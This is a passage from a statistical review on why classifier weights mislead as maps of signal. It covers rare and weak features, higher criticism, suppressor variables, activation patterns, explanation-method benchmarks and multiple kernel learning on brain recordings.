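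More features can make a spread-out signal impossible to learn. Rohban et al. (2013), in *An Impossibility Result for High Dimensional Supervised Learning*, studied two normally distributed classes with unknown means and covariances, where the number of signal dimensions grows faster than the number of training cases. In the worst case, every learning method ends up no better than chance, even if a classifier that knew the distributions would make almost no errors.

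### When useful features are rare and weak

Many studies fall between these two examples. A geneticist may expect a hundred of 10,000 genes to differ between patients and healthy people, each by too little to stand out. Donoho and Jin (2008), in *Feature Selection by Higher Criticism Thresholding*, worked out when a classifier can succeed in this situation. In their model, the noise is independent and every useful feature (one with a real difference between the groups) has a signal of the same size.

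Two numbers describe such a problem. Rarity is the share of useful features, ε. Strength, τ, is the size of a useful feature's difference in standard errors, so it grows with the sample size as well as with the signal. To compare problems of different sizes, Donoho and Jin express both through the number of features:

ε = p^(−β) and τ = √(2r log p).

A larger β means useful features are rarer, and a larger r means they are stronger. Among p features with no signal, the largest chance difference is about √(2 log p) standard errors, or 4.3 for 10,000 features. At r = 1, a useful feature's true difference is about as large as this, and at smaller r, chance differences can hide it.

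The phase diagram is a map of these problems with β on one axis and r on the other. Its main boundary is

- ρ(β) = 0 for β up to 1/2
- ρ(β) = β − 1/2 for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² for β above 3/4

As the number of features grows, and the number of training cases grows far more slowly, a classifier with the best possible cutoff approaches perfect accuracy if r is above this boundary and 50 percent if r is below it. A classifier built from the true δ would approach perfect accuracy on both sides, so the trained classifier fails below the boundary only because the useful features are unknown.

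For signals above the boundary, Donoho and Jin calculate the share of false positives among the features kept by the best-predicting cutoff. The results in the table are limits as the number of features grows, for β between 1/2 and 1.

| Strength | Prediction | False positives among kept features |
|---|---|---|
| r below ρ(β) | fails | |
| r between ρ(β) and β/3 | succeeds | nearly all |
| r between β/3 and β, and above ρ(β) | succeeds | (β − r)/(2r) |
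| r above β | succeeds | nearly none |

The second row applies only when β is below 3/4. At β = 0.6, for example, prediction succeeds from r = 0.1 upward, but nearly all kept features are false positives until r reaches 0.2. The share of false positives falls to half at r = 0.3 and approaches zero only at r = 0.6.

Below the boundary, methods that don't use cutoffs fail too, as Jin (2009) showed in *Impossibility of successful classification when useful features are rare and weak*. A later review, *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014), states that the error rate of any rule learned from the training data tends to at least one half there. *Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features* (Moryoussef and Kipnis, 2026) finds the same boundary for any fixed number of classes, and a higher one when the number of classes grows with the logarithm of the number of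 features.

Finding the useful features is harder than predicting the class. Jin and Ke count the errors in a map of the useful features as missed useful features plus false positives. When r is below β, every method makes about as many errors as there are useful features, which is no better than an empty map. When r is above β, a cutoff can find almost all of them with few false positives. Finding all of them with no false positives requires r above (1 + √(1 − β))². When r is between ρ(β) and β, a classifier can be highly accurate, but no method can produce a correct map of the useful features from the same data.

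The example with 4 useful features out of 1,000 and τ = 5 has β = 0.80 and r = 1.8. This r is well above β but below 2.1, the limit for finding every feature without errors. Consistent with this, in the direct calculation the cutoff of 0.74 finds most of the useful features but marks exactly the right four in only about 54 percent of samples.

### Why the best cutoff lets in false positives

Donoho and Jin's illustration has 10,000 features, 100 of them useful, with strengths between 2 and 4 standard errors. Suppose each useful feature has a strength of 2 standard errors and there are 20 cases per class. Each feature that passes the cutoff gets a weight of 1 or −1, depending on the sign of its estimated difference. A classifier with the true weights would classify 99.9 percent of cases correctly.

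| Cutoff (standard errors) | Features kept | Share of false positives | Useful features found | Cosine with δ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 500 | 90% | 50 | 0.22 | 76% |
| 2.7 | 93 | 74% | 24 | 0.25 | 79% |
| 3.5 | 11 | 41% | 7 | 0.20 | 73% |
| 4.5 | 0.7 | 10% | 0.6 | 0.05 | 56% |

The best cutoff for prediction is 2.7. It also gives the highest cosine similarity, yet three quarters of the marked features are false positives and three quarters of the useful features are missing. A researcher who wanted a map with only 10 percent false positives would need a cutoff of about 4.5, and about half of all samples would then produce an empty map. (For these values of β and r, the limit formula gives 65 percent false positives at the best cutoff, somewhat fewer than the 74 percent in the direct calculation.)

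False positives do limited damage to predictions because their random contributions partly cancel, while useful features all push the output in the right direction. If T of the N kept features are useful, the signal in the classifier's output grows with T and the noise with √N, so the best cutoff maximizes T/√N. Adding one feature increases √N by a fraction of about 1/(2N). It therefore improves the ratio if the new feature is more than half as likely to be useful as the average feature already kept.

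In the example, 26 percent of the kept features are useful, so it is worth adding features until the next one has only a 13 percent chance of being useful. Donoho and Jin prove this rule in a different form. When the cutoff is at its best value, a feature right at the cutoff has probability (1 + F)/2 of being a false positive, where F is the share of false positives among all kept features.

*On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables* (2012) reports the same pattern across classifiers with different numbers of features. The great majority of features in the most accurate models were always irrelevant, and models with less than 25 percent irrelevant features were far less accurate. Some classifiers were more than 90 percent accurate even with few training examples and features that were each only weakly related to the class.

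A map of the estimated differences would also exaggerate the signals of the correctly marked features. If their real difference is 2 standard errors and the cutoff is 2.7, they pass only when sampling error increases their estimated difference. The useful features that pass have an average estimated difference of 3.3 standard errors, about 65 percent more than their real difference. According to Donoho and Jin, the exaggeration approaches a factor of 2 in the part of the phase diagram where nearly all kept features are false positives.

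### Choosing a cutoff with higher criticism

The best cutoff depends on ε and τ, which a researcher doesn't know. Donoho and Jin estimate it with higher criticism, a method named after an idea of the statistician John Tukey. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) retells Tukey's story of a young scientist who runs 250 tests and is excited that 11 are significant at the 5 percent level. Chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed scoring the whole set of tests by taking the share of significant results minus the share expected by chance, and dividing this difference by its standard error. The young scientist's score is −0.43, and a score of 2 or more would suggest a real effect in at least one test.

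Higher criticism computes such a score at many significance levels. For feature selection, the steps are:

1. Compute a p-value π for the difference in each feature.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. For the i-th smallest p-value, compute √p · (i/p − π) / √((i/p)(1 − i/p)).
4. Find the i with the highest score among the smallest 10 percent of p-values, and keep the features up to that one.

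The score works because it approximates T/√N. If i features are kept, noise alone should produce about pπ of them, so i − pπ estimates the number of useful ones. For small i/p, the score is almost exactly (i − pπ)/√i. At the cutoff of 2.7 in the example, 93 features are kept, where noise alone would give 69. The score is therefore 24/√93 ≈ 2.5, and calculating it doesn't require an estimate of ε or τ.

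Donoho and Jin show that the ideal version of this cutoff, which uses the expected distribution of the features' scores instead of the observed one, succeeds wherever the best possible cutoff does. Two common alternatives succeed in fewer cases, only when r exceeds (1 − √(1 − β))². One keeps the share of false positives below a fixed level, such as 5 percent, and the other, the Bonferroni correction, limits their expected number. At β = 0.6, both need r above 0.135, while higher criticism needs r above only 0.10.

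Klaus and Strimmer (2011), in *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features*, compared higher criticism with a cutoff based on the probability that a feature with a given score is a false positive. They found the two cutoffs practically indistinguishable where the useful features can be identified. For weaker signals, the researcher has to choose between good predictions and a map with few false positives.

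Higher criticism can also test whether there is any signal at all. In their 2014 review, Donoho and Jin applied it to the activity of 3,571 genes in 38 patients with two types of leukemia, and of 12,533 genes in 32 patients with two types of lung tumor. The score was 6.1 for leukemia and 13.3 for the lung tumors. When they shuffled the data to remove the differences between the types, scores this high appeared in about 1 percent of shuffles for leukemia and less than 0.1 percent for the tumors. This is good evidence that some genes differ between the types, but a high score alone doesn't identify which ones.

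### What logistic regression and SVMs learn

Researchers usually fit logistic regression or an SVM instead of subtracting averages. Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, derived equations for the cosine similarity between the true signal and each classifier's weights. Their results hold for two normally distributed classes with independent noise when the numbers of features and cases are both large.

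With many features, some set of weights usually classifies every training case correctly. For the signal in the invented study, ‖δ‖² = 4, their equations imply that this perfect separation is almost certain with fewer than about 3.7 cases per feature, or about 1,850 per class for 1,000 features. Unpenalized logistic regression then has no finite solution, because scaling up weights that separate the classes always makes the training labels more probable. If a researcher fits it by gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, the direction of the weights approaches that of the SVM with the widest possible margin, so the two classifiers give the same map.

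Solving the equations for the invented study gives these cosine similarities:

| Cases per class | Difference of averages | SVM or unpenalized logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 500 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

With 50 cases per class, the choice of classifier hardly matters. When features far outnumber cases, nearly every training case lies exactly on the SVM's margin. The SVM's squared cosine is then 1 − n/p times the squared cosine for the difference of averages, where n is the total number of cases and p is the number of features. For 100 cases and 1,000 features, the factor is 0.9. The loss function also makes little difference in this situation. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) cites a comparison by Kini and Thrampoulidis in which training with logistic loss and with squared error gave almost identical test errors.

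The gap is larger when there are about as many cases as features. These classifiers adjust their weights to correlations in the training data, which are all accidental here, while the difference of averages ignores them. Unpenalized LDA has the same problem, which multiplies its squared cosine by 1 − p/n when there are more cases (n) than features (p). With 2,130 cases per class, LDA therefore reaches a cosine of only 0.79, compared with 0.90 for the difference of averages.

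Unpenalized logistic regression can't beat LDA on such data. *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization* (Mai and Liao, 2019) proves that squared error, which gives the same direction as LDA, is the best loss for two normal classes with a common covariance matrix. It also shows that the unpenalized weights point in the ideal direction on average, whichever loss is used. The losses differ in how much the weights scatter around that direction from one sample to another.

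This scatter can be larger than the signal in the weights. *Exact high-dimensional asymptotics for Support Vector Machine* (2019) calculated it for a penalized SVM with 2,000 cases and 2,000 features, using labels generated by a logistic model. Each weight was 0.28 times the true coefficient plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.40. For true coefficients of size 1, which was typical, about a quarter of the weights have the wrong sign. The cosine similarity between the full set of weights and the true coefficients is 0.57.

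A strong L2 penalty removes the fitted classifiers' disadvantage. It keeps all weights close to zero, where each training case has nearly the same influence on the fit. If the classes are equally large, the weights then become proportional to the difference of averages. With 500 cases per class, this raises the cosine from 0.53 to 0.71. The penalty improves accuracy as well as the map because there is no shared noise to cancel.

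An L2 penalty can't take advantage of a sparse signal. A rotation of the feature space can turn a signal in 4 features into an equally long signal in 1,000, and it leaves independent, equal noise unchanged. The weights of LDA, logistic regression and the SVM rotate with the data, with or without an L2 penalty, so their cosine similarity with δ is the same in both cases. To do better, a method has to work on the features individually, as a cutoff does. An L1 penalty on the estimated difference also does this, by setting small values to zero and moving the others toward zero by a fixed amount. Donoho and Jin find the same boundary between success and failure for this softer cutoff, although an L1 penalty selects features less reliably when they are correlated.

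## Simulated 64-channel data with a signal and a stronger distractor

Most brain recordings have both problems described so far: channels share noise, and there is too little data to estimate that noise exactly. Haufe and colleagues simulated 64-channel recordings of this kind. Because they set the signal themselves, they could score every map against it.

### The simulation and its results

The channels form an 8×8 grid, and each recording is the sum of three parts:

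- The signal appears in the upper left and lower left corners, with opposite signs. Its strength is the class label (−1 or 1) plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.
- The distractor appears in the upper left and upper right corners, also with opposite signs. Its strength varies independently of the class.
- Background noise affects all channels. Its covariance matrix is random and differs between datasets.

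The signal makes up 10 percent of the data, the distractor 60 percent and the background noise 30 percent. A correct map would mark the two left corners and leave the upper right corner blank.

Haufe and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 observations each. They fitted logistic regression without a penalty, with an L1 penalty and with an L2 penalty, and chose the penalty strengths by cross-validation. They then converted the weights into activation patterns by multiplying them by the data covariance, as in the two-channel case. They also computed each channel's correlation and covariance with the class, which doesn't require a classifier. Each map's score is its correlation with the true signal across the 64 channels. For maps with a mean of zero, this equals cosine similarity.

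| Map | Correlation with the true signal |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the class | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the class | 0.96–0.99 |
| Activation patterns | 0.96–0.99 |

(The results text attributes the 0.44 to ordinary least squares, although the methods describe unpenalized logistic regression. The two give nearly the same direction on data like these.)

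The three sets of weights looked very different, but all had large values in the upper right corner, where there is no signal. Their activation patterns were nearly identical and close to the truth. The differences between the three weight maps were statistically significant, while those among the activation patterns and the covariance map were not.

### Where the errors come from

A simplified version of the simulation, calculated here by hand, helps separate the causes. In this version, each corner patch has eight channels of equal strength, and the background noise is independent across channels. If the percentages refer to amplitudes, the total variances of signal, distractor and background noise are in the ratio 1 : 36 : 9. The background noise then has variance τ² = 9/64 ≈ 0.14 in every channel, and the distractor has variance g² = 36/16 = 2.25 in each channel it reaches.

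Let **a** be the signal pattern, with 1 in the upper left and −1 in the lower left, and **d** the distractor pattern, with 1 in the upper left and −1 in the upper right. Apart from the signal's own fluctuations, the noise covariance is τ²I + g²ddᵀ. Inverting it gives

w ∝ a − d · g²(dᵀa) / (τ² + g²dᵀd).

Here dᵀa = 8 and dᵀd = 16, so the factor in front of d is 18/36.14 = 0.50.

| Corner | True signal | Ideal weight | Correlation with the class |
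|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left (signal and distractor) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Lower left (signal only) | −1 | −1 | −0.39 |
| Upper right (distractor only) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The two upper corners get equal weights because the distractor has opposite signs there and cancels when the classifier adds them. The upper left corner gets half the weight of the lower left because raising its weight requires raising the upper right weight equally, which adds background noise but no signal.

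These ideal weights have a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the true signal, so the distractor explains only a small part of the drop to 0.44. Limited data explain some more of the drop. For labels of −1 and 1, the ideal least-squares weights have a squared length of 0.47. With 1,000 observations, sampling error adds about 0.27 to this squared length, which lowers the cosine to 0.87 × √(0.47/0.74) = 0.69.

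The rest probably comes from the random covariance of the background noise. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives extra weight to directions with little noise, and in the simulation these directions are unrelated to the signal. If half of all directions had nine times the noise variance of the other half, this effect alone would limit the cosine to about 0.78. It would also explain why the map of unpenalized weights was complex and did not resemble the signal.

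The simplified version comes close to the other scores. The class difference is equally large in both left corners, but the distractor adds so much variance in the upper left that the correlation with the class is only 0.11 there, compared with 0.39 in the lower left. The correlation map therefore has a cosine of 0.88 with the true signal, close to the 0.87 that Haufe and colleagues measured. The covariance map, which doesn't divide by the variance, reaches about 0.96. Most of its remaining error comes from chance differences in the distractor between the two classes.

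### Why penalties did not remove the false weights

An L2 penalty adds λ to τ² in the formula for the weights. With λ at ten times the background noise variance, the upper right corner still has 0.48 times the weight of the lower left. Halving the false weight would require a λ of about 36, which is 256 times the background noise variance of a channel. It has to be this large because λ must be comparable to the variance from the distractor.

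Cross-validation is unlikely to choose such a strong penalty, because a classifier that used the true signal pattern as its weights would be right only 59 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the ideal weights. The moderate penalties that help prediction mainly reduce sampling error and the extra weight on quiet directions. This fits the results, where the L2 penalty raised the score from 0.44 to 0.76 but left the upper right corner marked.

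The L1 penalty did worse than L2, although the signal is present in only a minority of the channels. There are two likely reasons. First, good weights for these data are not sparse, because they must use the upper right corner to cancel the distractor and many other channels to cancel background noise. Second, an L1 penalty may keep only some of the neighboring channels that carry the same signal, and each dropped channel is an error in the map. In the simplified version, a map that kept four of the eight channels in each left corner and made no other mistake would score only 0.71. Haufe and colleagues did not test these two causes separately.

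They argue more generally that the penalty applies to the wrong quantity. A researcher may have good reason to believe that few brain regions respond to a stimulus, but that concerns the activation pattern a, and the penalty acts on the weights w. Because a is proportional to Σₓw, the assumption that a given penalty on w implies about the signal depends on the data covariance Σₓ.

They therefore suggest putting the constraint on the pattern. In the simulation, they did this by regressing the channels on the classifier's output with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. The resulting patterns scored slightly lower than the ordinary ones with 1,000 observations and slightly higher with fewer. They also recommend keeping the penalty on the weights when data are scarce, because an activation pattern can be no better than the classifier output used to compute it.

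Their conclusion that regularization doesn't make weights more interpretable is too strong for their own results, since both penalties brought the map much closer to the truth. But neither penalty removed the map's most misleading feature, and someone who saw only the L2 weights could not have told the false corner from the two real ones.

### False weights that pass a significance test

Haufe and colleagues note that the weights in the upper right corner were highly stable across the 100 datasets and would count as significantly different from zero. A significance test on a weight checks whether the ideal weight is zero, and the ideal weights in that corner are not zero. The background noise changed from dataset to dataset, but the distractor always had the same pattern, so cancelling it always required weights in the same place.

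In the simplified version, a single weight in that corner is about 1.5 standard errors from zero in one dataset, and its average over 100 datasets is about 15. More data would therefore make the false finding more significant. Disturbances in real recordings, such as heartbeats, often have a fixed pattern too and can produce the same kind of stable weights.

The rest of the weight map was unstable. On average, the weights varied much more between datasets than the activation patterns did, because the weights depend on the noise covariance. Haufe and colleagues also report that, in practice, even recordings of one person in one session often give quite different weights, while the patterns change little. They conclude that averaging patterns across recordings is easier to justify than averaging weights.

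The researchers also compared weights and activation patterns on a real recording. A person sat in a parked car with closed eyes for five minutes while 59 electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity. An algorithm extracted five components with a strong alpha rhythm (8 to 13 cycles per second). The true signal was unknown, so the researchers tested whether each map was physically plausible by looking for a single electrical source in the brain that could produce it. For the activation patterns, the best source reproduced the map with a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98. For the weights, the correlation was only 0.27 to 0.56, and the best-fitting sources lay at the very surface of the brain.

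### A stronger signal can make the fitted weights worse

As in the two-channel case, a stronger signal would not change the direction of the weights if the data were unlimited. With limited data and independent noise, a stronger signal improved the map, but in the simplified 64-channel version it can make the map worse. In the table, the distractor and the background noise stay at 60 and 30, and only the amplitude of the signal changes. The accuracy is that of the ideal classifier, and the two maps come from 1,000 observations.

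| Signal amplitude | Accuracy | Cosine, unpenalized weights | Cosine, class difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 80% | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 83% | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 84% | 0.33 | 1.00 |

This happens because the signal's strength is the class label plus a random number, and amplifying the signal amplifies both. Even a perfect measurement of the signal would therefore predict the class only 84 percent of the time. During fitting, the classifier uses chance correlations with the other channels to explain the labels that the signal can't predict. The weights that result from these correlations stay about the same size as the signal grows, while the useful weights shrink because a larger signal needs a smaller multiplier. A growing share of the map therefore comes from chance correlations.

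Many experiments could have this problem. People's responses to the same picture vary from one viewing to the next, and a better scanner would record this variation more clearly along with the average response. An L2 penalty would remove much of the accidental weight. The map of the difference between the class means doesn't have this problem and improves steadily as the signal gets stronger.

### Testing other measures of importance

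In 2021, Wilming and colleagues turned this kind of simulation into a benchmark for explanation methods, which assign importance to each input of an AI model. All dependencies in their data were linear. They counted a feature as important only if it was statistically associated with the class, but common methods still gave importance to suppressors. The two-channel proofs from 2023, described earlier, showed why this happens even with unlimited data.

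Some methods give importance to suppressors because they reduce to the weights when the model is linear. Gradients measure how much the output changes when one input changes slightly, which for a linear model is the weight itself. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026), layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back through its layers, also reduces to the weights for a linear model. The paper reports that integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations, which look for changes to the input that would change the output, give importance to suppressors too.

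A later benchmark, XAI-TRIS, extended the tests to neural networks and to problems that no linear classifier can solve. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) used a version with 40,000 images of 64×64 pixels. Each image is a weighted sum of noise and one or two small four-block shapes, like Tetris pieces. The weight α on the shapes sets the signal-to-noise ratio and ranges from 0.1 to 0.9.

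In the first of three tasks, which is linear, a T in the upper left means one class and an L in the lower right means the other. In the second, both shapes appear in every image, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign or opposite signs. In the third, the shapes move and rotate at random. Each task has a version with independent noise and a version with noise blurred across neighboring pixels. The blurring turns background pixels into suppressors.

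Gjølbye and colleagues scored each method with two measures, and lower scores are better on both. The earth mover's distance is the work needed to move the map's importance onto the true pixels, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. The importance mass error is the share of total importance outside the true pixels. This second measure doesn't penalize a map for leaving out true pixels, since a network may not need all of them. They analyzed only networks with at least 90 percent accuracy, so the scores measure how well a method explains a successful classifier.

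One of their tests separates the effect of shared noise from that of signal strength. In the task with two signed shapes, they kept α at 0.2 and gradually replaced independent noise with blurred noise. The maps of all existing methods got worse, although the signal-to-noise ratio stayed the same.

They also included two edge-detection filters, which use only the image, not the network. When the shapes moved and the noise was blurred, these filters did at least as well as every explanation method tested, because the shapes had sharp outlines. A good score on such a benchmark can therefore come from properties of the image. *Feature salience* (2026) found a related bias in a controlled study, where explanation methods mostly marked visually striking features, whether these were informative, a nuisance or absent from the training data.

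### Activation patterns for non-linear models

The method that Gjølbye and colleagues propose, PatternLocal, extends activation patterns to neural networks. It explains one input at a time:

1. Fit a linear model that imitates the network near this input. Its weights are a local weight map.
2. Compute the linear model's output ỹ for the training data, and give more influence to observations close to the input.
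3. Regress each feature on ỹ. With an L2 penalty of strength λ, the importance of feature j is Cov(x_j, ỹ)/(Var(ỹ) + λ).

The last formula is the activation pattern with local averages. The regression uses the output of the linear model instead of the true class because the aim is to explain what the network has learned, including its mistakes.

Their illustration has two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. Its local weights at any input are proportional to (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). For an input with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, they are (−1, 2, 3), so the suppressor x₃ has the largest weight.

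If the covariance is computed from all the data, the covariance between x₃ and ỹ is Var(d) × (−1 − 2 + 3) = 0, and the pattern is (−1, 2, 0). Favoring nearby observations changes the covariances, so Gjølbye and colleagues are incorrect when they state that x₃ gets exactly zero however strongly the method favors them. Suppose d has variance 1 and an observation's influence falls off with distance as a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The pattern is then proportional to (−1, 3, 2), so x₃, the suppressor, gets two thirds of the largest value. With a standard deviation of 5, it gets only 6 percent of the largest value. The correction therefore works well only if the neighborhood is wide.

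On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on the two non-linear tasks, except that the edge filters matched or beat it for moving shapes in blurred noise. PatternLocal's scores stayed stable in the test that replaced independent noise with blurred noise. However, the researchers tuned the methods' settings by comparing their maps with the true pixels of validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and three of the gradient-based methods had none. Users with real data can't tune the settings this way because they don't know the true pixels.

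The results were weaker on brain scans to which other researchers had added artificial lesions. The network had to distinguish compact lesions from irregular ones, and PatternLocal and LIME worked with groups of neighboring pixels.

| Method | Distance, whole map | Distance, importance above 0.9 | Misplaced importance, whole map | Misplaced importance, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 97% | 83% |
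| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97% | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89% | 54% |

Over the whole map, PatternLocal did worse than all the gradient-based methods and both edge filters. Gjølbye and colleagues consider it more realistic to look only at the most important regions. PatternLocal had the smallest distance of all the methods in those regions, but 83 percent of the importance it assigned there lay outside the lesions. Integrated gradients misplaced less importance on average, but its results varied greatly between images. The pixel groups were also too coarse to match the lesions exactly.

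PatternLocal needs training data similar to the input, and the same position has to mean the same thing in every image, which is roughly true of brain scans but not of holiday photographs. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) develops another generalization of activation patterns for additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. These models are often recommended because they are easy to interpret, but they too give importance to suppressors.

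### Should a suppressor count as important?

All these benchmarks treat assigning importance to a suppressor as an error, but not everyone accepts this standard. Haufe and colleagues defend it in their 2026 paper, where they call it the statistical association property. A method has this property if it assigns importance only to features that are, on their own, statistically associated with the target.

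They give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model has to correct for age. Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal pressure is 100 plus half a person's age, and that the model's score is the excess over this value. If two patients both have a pressure of 140, a 40-year-old scores 20 and an 80-year-old scores 0. The patients differ only in age, so an explanation that leaves out age can't account for their different scores.

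The sensitivity axiom, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017 together with integrated gradients, requires methods to include age in such a case. If an input and a reference input differ in one feature and the model's outputs differ, that feature must get some importance. Under the statistical association property, age must get none because it has no association with the disease, so no method can satisfy both requirements for this model. Chen and colleagues' loan example supports the sensitivity axiom, since a rejected applicant wants to know what the bank's model computes.

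Haufe and colleagues reply that axioms like sensitivity are useful sanity checks but don't establish that an explanation is correct for any particular purpose. A doctor who sees that age is important may wrongly conclude that the disease becomes more common with age. A scientist looking for causes may follow up the wrong variable. A hiring model may use a weight on sex to remove the influence of sex from another feature, so the weight alone doesn't show that the model discriminates.

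They also question what it means for a model to use a feature. In one of their examples, x₁ = y − x₂, and the model adds x₁ and x₂, so its output is y, which has no relation to x₂. If x₂ changes in the world, x₁ changes by the opposite amount and the output stays the same. The output changes with x₂ only if someone edits x₂ in the data and leaves x₁ alone. The sensitivity axiom is about such edits. In the blood pressure example, this means comparing two people who differ in age but not in pressure. Such people exist, so the axiom is more reasonable there than where the edited data could never occur.

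Deleting a feature and measuring the loss of accuracy doesn't show whether the feature contains the signal either. Deleting a suppressor makes predictions worse, so a method that marks suppressors passes this test, which many researchers use to check whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

The two sides disagree less than the axioms suggest. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, including suppressors. They argue that no single explanation can serve this developer, a regulator and a doctor at once, and that each method should come with a statement of the question it answers.

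The importance assigned to a suppressor is ambiguous even for questions about the model. *Feature salience* discusses a watermark that has no relation to the class but helps a network remove unwanted variation from images. An explanation may highlight the watermark just as it would if the network had learned to recognize the class by it. A network that recognizes the class by the watermark will fail when the watermark disappears, while one that only uses it to remove noise may do equally well on images without it. Likewise, in the heartbeat example, subtracting channel 2 does no harm if the heartbeat disappears from both channels, but if only the sensor on channel 2 fails, the heartbeat remains in channel 1 and accuracy drops.

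The statistical association property can miss features that are informative only in combination. *cc-Shapley* stresses that such interactions are vital to the performance of machine learning models. In PatternLocal's example, the class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so neither x₁ nor x₂ alone is associated with the class. If the property were applied literally, none of the three features would count as important. Gjølbye and colleagues avoid this by defining the true features based on how they generated the data. With real data, a researcher would need to know how the features arise to tell an interaction from a suppressor.

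This difficulty does not arise for a linear classifier and two normally distributed classes with the same covariance. A feature is then associated with the class exactly when its mean differs between the classes, so the property requires a map to be zero wherever δ is zero.

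## A known signal added to recordings from electrodes in the brain

Haufe and colleagues' 64-channel simulation used a single signal strength and computer-generated noise. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) objected that such examples are special cases with a low signal-to-noise ratio. They added an artificial signal to a real brain recording, which served as the noise, and varied the signal's strength and the number of channels that carried it.

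### A resting patient and an invented experiment

The recording came from 64 electrodes inside the skull of one patient with epilepsy, who rested for five minutes with closed eyes. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda pretended that the patient had seen a stimulus of type A or B every 1.9 seconds, in random order. Since there were no stimuli, the two conditions differed only by chance until the researchers added a signal.

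The researchers discarded electrodes with pathological activity or too much noise, which left 38 channels. In each channel they measured the power of fast brain activity (70 to 170 cycles per second) and expressed it in standard deviations of its baseline. After removing bad trials, they had 60 trials of type A and 56 of type B. Each one-second trial had 1,001 time points per channel, or 38,038 features across all channels.

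The artificial signal was a step with smoothed edges that lasted the whole second. The researchers added it to every A trial in the chosen channels, and its height in each channel was

height = SNR × standard deviation of the average B trace.

The average B trace is the mean of the 56 B trials at each time point. The SNR ran from 1 to 8 in steps of 0.5, and the number of active channels from 2 to 38 in steps of 2, giving 285 datasets. The paper defines sparsity, S, as the share of active channels, so S rises from about 5 to 100 percent as the signal becomes less sparse.

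These SNRs overstate how strong the signal is in a single trial, because they are calculated after averaging 56 trials, which removes most of the noise. In the paper's example of a real response to faces, an SNR of 5.06 corresponded to an average height of 0.53 baseline standard deviations, or about 0.1 per unit of SNR. If the artificial signal converts the same way, its height was about 0.1 at an SNR of 1 and 0.84 at an SNR of 8, so even the strongest signal was smaller than the typical noise at one moment of one trial. The SNR also depends on the number of trials, because with four times as many, the average trace would vary half as much and the same brain response would have twice the SNR.

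For comparison, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda estimated SNRs between −4 and 10 in real recordings from eight people who viewed faces and body parts. In 16 real datasets, typically 2 to 20 percent of the channels responded selectively to faces. Only three of the experiment's 19 levels of S fall in that range.

### Grouping the features by channel

The researchers trained an SVM and a sparse multiple kernel learning (MKL) classifier on each dataset. The SVM ignores which channel a feature belongs to, while sparse MKL treats the 1,001 time points of a channel as a group.

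A kernel is a table of the similarities between all pairs of trials. Here each channel c has its own kernel K_c, in which the similarity of two trials is the sum of the products of their features. The SVM uses the plain sum of the 38 kernels, which is equivalent to putting all features in one long list. MKL uses a weighted sum,

K = Σ d_c K_c, with d_c ≥ 0 and Σ d_c = 1,

and learns the contributions d_c together with the weights. If all contributions were equal, MKL would be an ordinary SVM, as Schrouff, Mourão-Miranda and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding intracranial EEG data with multiple kernel learning method*, point out.

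The constraint on the contributions sets many of them to exactly zero. Schrouff, Monteiro and colleagues (2018), in *Embedding Anatomical or Functional Knowledge in Whole-Brain Multiple Kernel Learning Models*, give the penalty as ½ Σ ‖w_c‖²/d_c, where ‖w_c‖ is the length of the weight vector of channel c. For given weights, this penalty is smallest when each d_c is proportional to ‖w_c‖. Inserting these values leaves

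½ (Σ ‖w_c‖)²,

while the SVM's penalty is ½ Σ ‖w_c‖². MKL therefore applies an L1 penalty to whole channels and an L2 penalty within each channel. A channel either drops out completely or keeps all its time points.

Grouping helps when the groups match the signal. In the study with Monteiro, the groups were regions from a brain atlas. For scans of one person viewing faces and houses, MKL used 14 of 116 regions and was 98 percent accurate, compared with 93 percent for an SVM. For scans of people with and without dementia, where the useful information seemed to be more spread out, the best MKL model was 68 percent accurate and the best SVM 70 percent.

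The choice of groups can be unstable, as with other L1 penalties. The 2016 study used electrode recordings from three patients who did arithmetic or other tasks. Each group was one electrode in one frequency band. For one patient, 180 of the 240 groups had a nonzero contribution in at least one of ten rounds of training, but only 11 did in all ten.

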